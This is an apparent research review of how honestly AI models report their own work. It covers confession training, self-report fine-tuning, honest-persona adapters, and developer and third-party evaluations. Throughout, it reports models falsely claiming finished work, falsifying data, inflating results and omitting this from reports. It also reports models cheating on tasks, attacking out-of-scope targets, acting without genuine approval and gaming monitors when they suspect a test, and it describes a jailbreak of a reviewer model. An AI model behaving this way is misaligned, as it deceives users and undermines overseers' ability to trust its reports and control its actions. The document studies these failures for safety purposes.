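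In a small replication with Qwen3-8B, confessions also became more honest with training. The replication doesn't test the argument about weak judges, because the confessions were scored by a program that counted the words correctly, so a false confession could not pass as true. The smaller model also never discovered the labelling trick, so the prompt had to include an instruction to write the counts. It stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a demanding reviewer or said that failed answers would count against it. When the prompt told it to claim full compliance even when that was false, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

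### More honest or more thorough?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. Before that training, the model already confessed well when asked to. The training tasks gave it no clear reason to lie in a confession, and the tests may not have either. When the trained model failed to confess, the cause was confusion or ambiguity rather than deliberate omission. OpenAI's researchers then examined the untrained model's failures and found no deliberate omissions there either. If the model wasn't lying before training, training can't have made it lie less. Marks's best guess is that training made its reports more thorough.

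Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, who worked on the method, accepted much of this. Wu agreed that thoroughness might explain the gain but did not rule out greater honesty. Barak and Wu also argued that the model had not just learned to score well with the judge used in training, because the tests used a different judge, which checked whether the model had confessed to one specific kind of misbehaviour.

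Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, and their results fit the explanation based on thoroughness. When the model had misbehaved, training made it less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had, and more likely to name the instruction it had broken and explain why. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. A strict judge counts this as a failure to confess, although the report is partly honest.

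Wu cited the word-count experiment as a case where the model started deceiving a judge without anyone teaching it to. That experiment had no comparison run without the confession reward. Barak expected that confessions would not have improved without it, while Marks thought they might have improved anyway as the model learned to cheat. A clearer test of honesty would start with a model that lies when asked about its behaviour.

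### Teaching a model to admit falsehoods

GPT-4.1 lies about a secret goal if its instructions tell it to. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used this behavior in *Spilling the Beans* to test a method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 factual questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the model gives the right answer and, when asked whether that answer was true, says yes. In the other, it gives a false answer and says no to the same question. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers.

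They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one task, it worked as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. In another, it booked flights for a group but used only one expensive airline. Before the fine-tuning, the model denied having a hidden goal every time. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to having one, and it almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. The F1 score, which takes both into account, rose from 0 to 0.98. When asked further questions, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. It still pursued the hidden goals as often as before, so the training changed only what it reported.

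The model was instructed to tell these lies, so if it obeys its system prompt less, it will also keep fewer secrets. After the fine-tuning, it followed its system prompt in 61% of conflicts with the user, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the effect but was probably not the main cause.

Their other experiments suggest that training a model to make admissions does little for its honesty unless those admissions match what it believes. They collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training the model to correctly call that answer false produced little honesty about hidden goals. Training it to call the answer true, which was incorrect but matched its belief, restored much of the effect.

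The method's main drawback is that it trains the model to say false things. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested it on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer. A model fine-tuned on supplied falsehoods got 48% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original model. A model fine-tuned on its own mistakes got only 11% wrong, but its honesty carried over much less to new situations. In one test, the prompt told the model to defend an answer and hide any mistake in it. The version trained on supplied falsehoods confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. The difference was 5 points for the version trained on its own mistakes, about the same as before training.

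Chaurasia and colleagues found little support for one possible explanation, that a model often accepts its own mistakes as true, so confessing to them doesn't teach it to stop lying. Training on mistakes the model made often gave nearly the same results as training on mistakes it made only occasionally. The cause is still unknown, and all of these results come from one model.

Marks's group at Anthropic trained models to report on their own deception without first teaching them to give false answers. Across five unfamiliar settings, three of them with models that had been trained to lie, the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. The group also tried rewarding only honesty in a marked section of the output, hoping that a model would tell the truth there even if it lied elsewhere. No version did better than training the model to be honest in ordinary conversation and then using the marked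 section without any special training. Models often repeated in the honest-only section the lies they told elsewhere. OpenAI's confessions rely partly on the same idea of rewarding only honesty in a separate section, and Barak is more optimistic about it.

Results from models trained to lie call for some caution. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many such models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed what a model believes, its false statement is an error rather than a lie, and a method that fails to expose it may not be at fault. Training to detect lies may also not generalize well. Anthropic found that fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted ones on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, and larger prompted models often beat both.

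### An honest persona that can be switched on

Self-report fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers the user. The software then switches it on, and the model reviews its answer as an "honest persona" and passes or fails it. The user never sees the review, and the software removes it before the conversation continues, so it can't affect later answers. Developers can therefore make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the assistant less useful.

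To create training examples, a stronger model wrote pairs of prompts for the same task, one neutral and one likely to cause misbehaviour. A prompt for feedback on an essay might add that the user must not be upset. The stronger model saw both prompts and both answers when it wrote the reviews. An outside reader who saw only one answer would lack this information, so the adapter could not learn the job by imitating such a reader.

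Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that earlier researchers had built as a challenge for auditors. The model had learned to exploit invented preferences of a reward model, such as higher scores for answers that give countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
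| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, adapter off while reading the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% |

Ordinary Llama caught almost half of the exploits from the text, without knowing about the invented preferences. The 50-point gap between it and the honest persona doesn't measure only inside knowledge, because Ordinary Llama also had no training as a reviewer. The written reviews are more convincing evidence of inside knowledge. They often described the specific preference that the model had exploited, and some named a fictional Oxford study from the model's training, which an outsider could not have known about.

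Dietz and colleagues suggest that the honest persona benefits from access to the model's internal states from when it answered. The last row of the table makes this less certain. Turning the adapter off while the model read its answer preserved those states exactly, yet the reviews were less accurate. The persona may rely more on what the weights store about the model's habits than on traces of how the model wrote a particular answer.

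The honest persona also worked on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training. A version trained without any examples of reward hacking or flattery reached the same overall accuracy of 96.0%. However, an automated attacker that targeted the review got the persona to approve harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding a short warning to the review prompt stopped the attacks on one of the two models tested.

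### Errors the model has not noticed

A model can't confess an error it hasn't detected. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. In the small replication, most of the untrained models' false reports about word counts disappeared when the models had to number every word in their reasoning before confessing. This suggests that the false reports came from a failure to check the count rather than an unwillingness to report it.

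Invented statistics are an especially difficult case. Dietz and colleagues' honest persona was very bad at detecting them unless its training included examples. They suggest that a model may have no internal record that a figure it made up is false, whereas it does have some record of flattering a user.

Noticing more errors can matter more than reporting them more honestly, as a rough calculation shows. If a model makes 100 errors, notices 40 and honestly reports 95% of those, the user hears about 38. Perfect honesty would raise that to 40, while noticing 80 errors at the same reporting rate would raise it to 76. Some models, however, recognize their failures but don't always report them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), nearly every agent that cheated recognized that it was cheating, but what the agents told the user varied widely between models.

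Barak and colleagues note that confessions can also miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even if the model answers every question honestly. A chain of thought can reveal such problems because it has no fixed form. In early tests of whether a monitor could tell what had influenced an answer, the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought.

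A model's stated confidence can warn users about errors that the model can't confess because it doesn't know it made them. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, about 30 of them will be wrong, so users know to check the ones that matter most. But this works only if the model stays calibrated on the questions people actually ask, and models trained with RLCR were far from calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

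## How reliably do current models check and report their own work?

Much of the evidence about the systems people use in late 2026 comes from system cards, in which developers describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Outside groups have tested both models, as well as the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and models from other companies.

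Almost all published figures come from evaluations rather than live use. Some evaluations are designed to provoke failure, so they exaggerate how often failures happen. Others use simulations based on real conversations, or realistic tasks that evaluators set and graded.

### False reports of finished work

One of OpenAI's tests used coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final messages. A message failed if, for example, it falsely reported that the model had finished an action, checked its work or was still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as Astra. A second test, also designed to elicit failures, used a task that normally required a search but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such deception,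 so the ratios compare the models but don't show how often users receive false reports.

Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task that was also designed to provoke dishonesty. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, compared with about 34 runs expected at its earlier rate. But when Apollo asked about the falsified labels afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

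Other companies' models have the same problem. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. OpenAI's confession training targets this kind of failure.

Models can also produce misleading results without an incentive to do so. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of research ability in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of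 one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average.

Both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. After Owen and Bye excluded the inflated gains and adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement that a method published by human researchers did, and Fable 5's achieved none of it.

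The write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that this wasn't directly untrue. A checker that looked only for false statements could therefore have passed much of both write-ups, even though they would have misled a reader.

### First attempts and a preference for their own work

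Epoch also gives models tasks from its staff's regular work and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra needed to check why the runs had failed. Training it to be more honest would not have helped here, because it apparently believed the finding.

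Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

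These habits reinforce each other, because a model that prefers its draft to a better version has little reason to revise it, and without a second version it has nothing to compare the draft with. Models trained on two attempts per problem also often stopped changing their answers, but Epoch's results don't show whether training caused the same habit in the models it tested.

Part of the cause may be that models judge work more favorably when it appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models assess actions by coding agents and other tool-using agents. The models tended to rate an action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own part of the conversation than when the user presented it. Tsui found a similar difference for errors in short answers. This matters for coding agents that review their own changes before anyone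 else does.

A developer can reduce this bias by starting a new conversation and presenting the work as the user's. That won't help if the bias is only a preference for the style the model was trained to write in, because that preference doesn't depend on who the author seems to be.

### Simulating use with 54,218 real tasks

To estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a simulation based on tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each of 54,218 tasks, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had each model write a new ending. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 describes an action, such as deleting stored data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

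| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The difference in severe flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally prone to severe misbehaviour and the flags were independent, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

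The minor flags are more relevant to how well models report their work, because OpenAI cites overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples of minor misbehaviour. Astra still received a minor flag on about one task in seven. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty became less common, but flags for searching for login credentials became more common.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than the older GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Some of Astra's improvement over Sol may therefore only reverse that decline.

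The monitor based its ratings on the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's failures. If it caught half as large a share of failures for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models failed equally often. This is more of a concern for concealed doubts than for highly destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise without reading the reasoning.

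The simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. It chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In an earlier check on ChatGPT conversations, simulated rates of prohibited content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. But OpenAI's employees use Codex differently than its customers do, so the company treats the results mainly as evidence about risks from its internal use.

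### Cheating rates across companies

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

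The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Four figures come from the tracker's front page and the other four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
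| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name doesn't reliably predict how a particular model behaves. An average can also hide a weakness, since a model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%.

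Models that cheat less don't necessarily perform better. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests but did much worse on Epoch's tasks.

Low cheating rates may also not carry over to harder tasks. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while models can find an honest solution. Simple changes to make the test environments harder to exploit lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%. The models still completed as many tasks, so developers can prevent much of this cheating without changing the model.

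### Stopping for the user's approval

A confirmation policy sets out when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, for example before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. OpenAI sets rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on its models can add their own. The model learns in training to follow such policies, but the policy itself is part of the prompt, so OpenAI can change the rules quickly without retraining the model.

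OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. These tests were also built to provoke failure, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agent caused an unwanted outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
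|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted outcomes but made little difference to Astra's. Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, probably because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which left fewer mistakes for the policy to prevent. A difference as small as 3.4% to 3.0% could easily be due to chance unless each version had about 15,000 runs.

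For both models, the policy worked best on transactions and less well on leaks. An agent can easily recognise that it is about to buy something, but it may leak data by attaching the wrong file to a routine email without realising there is anything to ask about.

Approval also helps only if the agent describes the action accurately and waits for the reply. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

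### Knowing that an action is wrong

In those simulations, Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity problems, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took such actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although it had respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests.

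In a group of runs especially likely to lead to violations, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, yet it often broke those limits anyway. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI reports a related problem in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. When asked separately, the model often judged that an attack would be harmful, but it attacked no less often when told during the task that the target was a real, unrelated person.

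*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes cheat after being told not to, even while referring to that instruction in their reasoning.

A model that can recognise a bad action when asked may still take it. Adding "consider whether this is harmful" to the prompt may lead the model to judge the action correctly without changing what it does next. A developer can instead have the software block the action unless a separate review approves it.

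### When a model suspects a test

OpenAI uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat its behaviour, rather than only about the task. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. An agent is only metagaming if it wonders whether a problem is impossible by design and keeps working as before. If it avoids a file it would otherwise have opened because it suspects a trap, that is oversight gaming, and the test result makes the agent look more trustworthy than it is.

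Tests can understate how often an agent misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. For example, if an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does, and it suspects a test in half of the test runs, the measured rate will be 5.5%. In real use, where it almost never suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10%. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in experiments on reward-seeking, a version of o3 kept or broke promises depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

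Models now often write that they may be in a test:

| Setting | Model | Share of runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of Codex use | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulation of Codex use | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
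| The original Codex conversations | Several models | 0.76% |

Because of these rates and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo does not consider Astra's low rate of misbehaviour, including the 17 falsified runs in 10,000, substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A model can also look worse in a test because it suspects the environment isn't real. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in real life. AISI hasn't determined how much this affected the results. But in real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they broke limits, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little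 protection.

OpenAI looked for oversight gaming by having GPT-5.4 Thinking read the chains of thought from its tests. Astra gamed oversight more than GPT-5.6 Sol in some cases and less in others. The method relies on interpreting what the model wrote, so it can't establish that a suspicion caused the behaviour, and it misses suspicions the model never wrote down. Developers can't safely solve the problem by penalising suspicious-looking reasoning, because that can teach a model to hide it.

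In the Codex simulation, OpenAI also compared the models after removing every task on which either model's output mentioned that it might be a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all the tasks. Written suspicions of being tested therefore don't explain Astra's better results there, though unwritten ones might.
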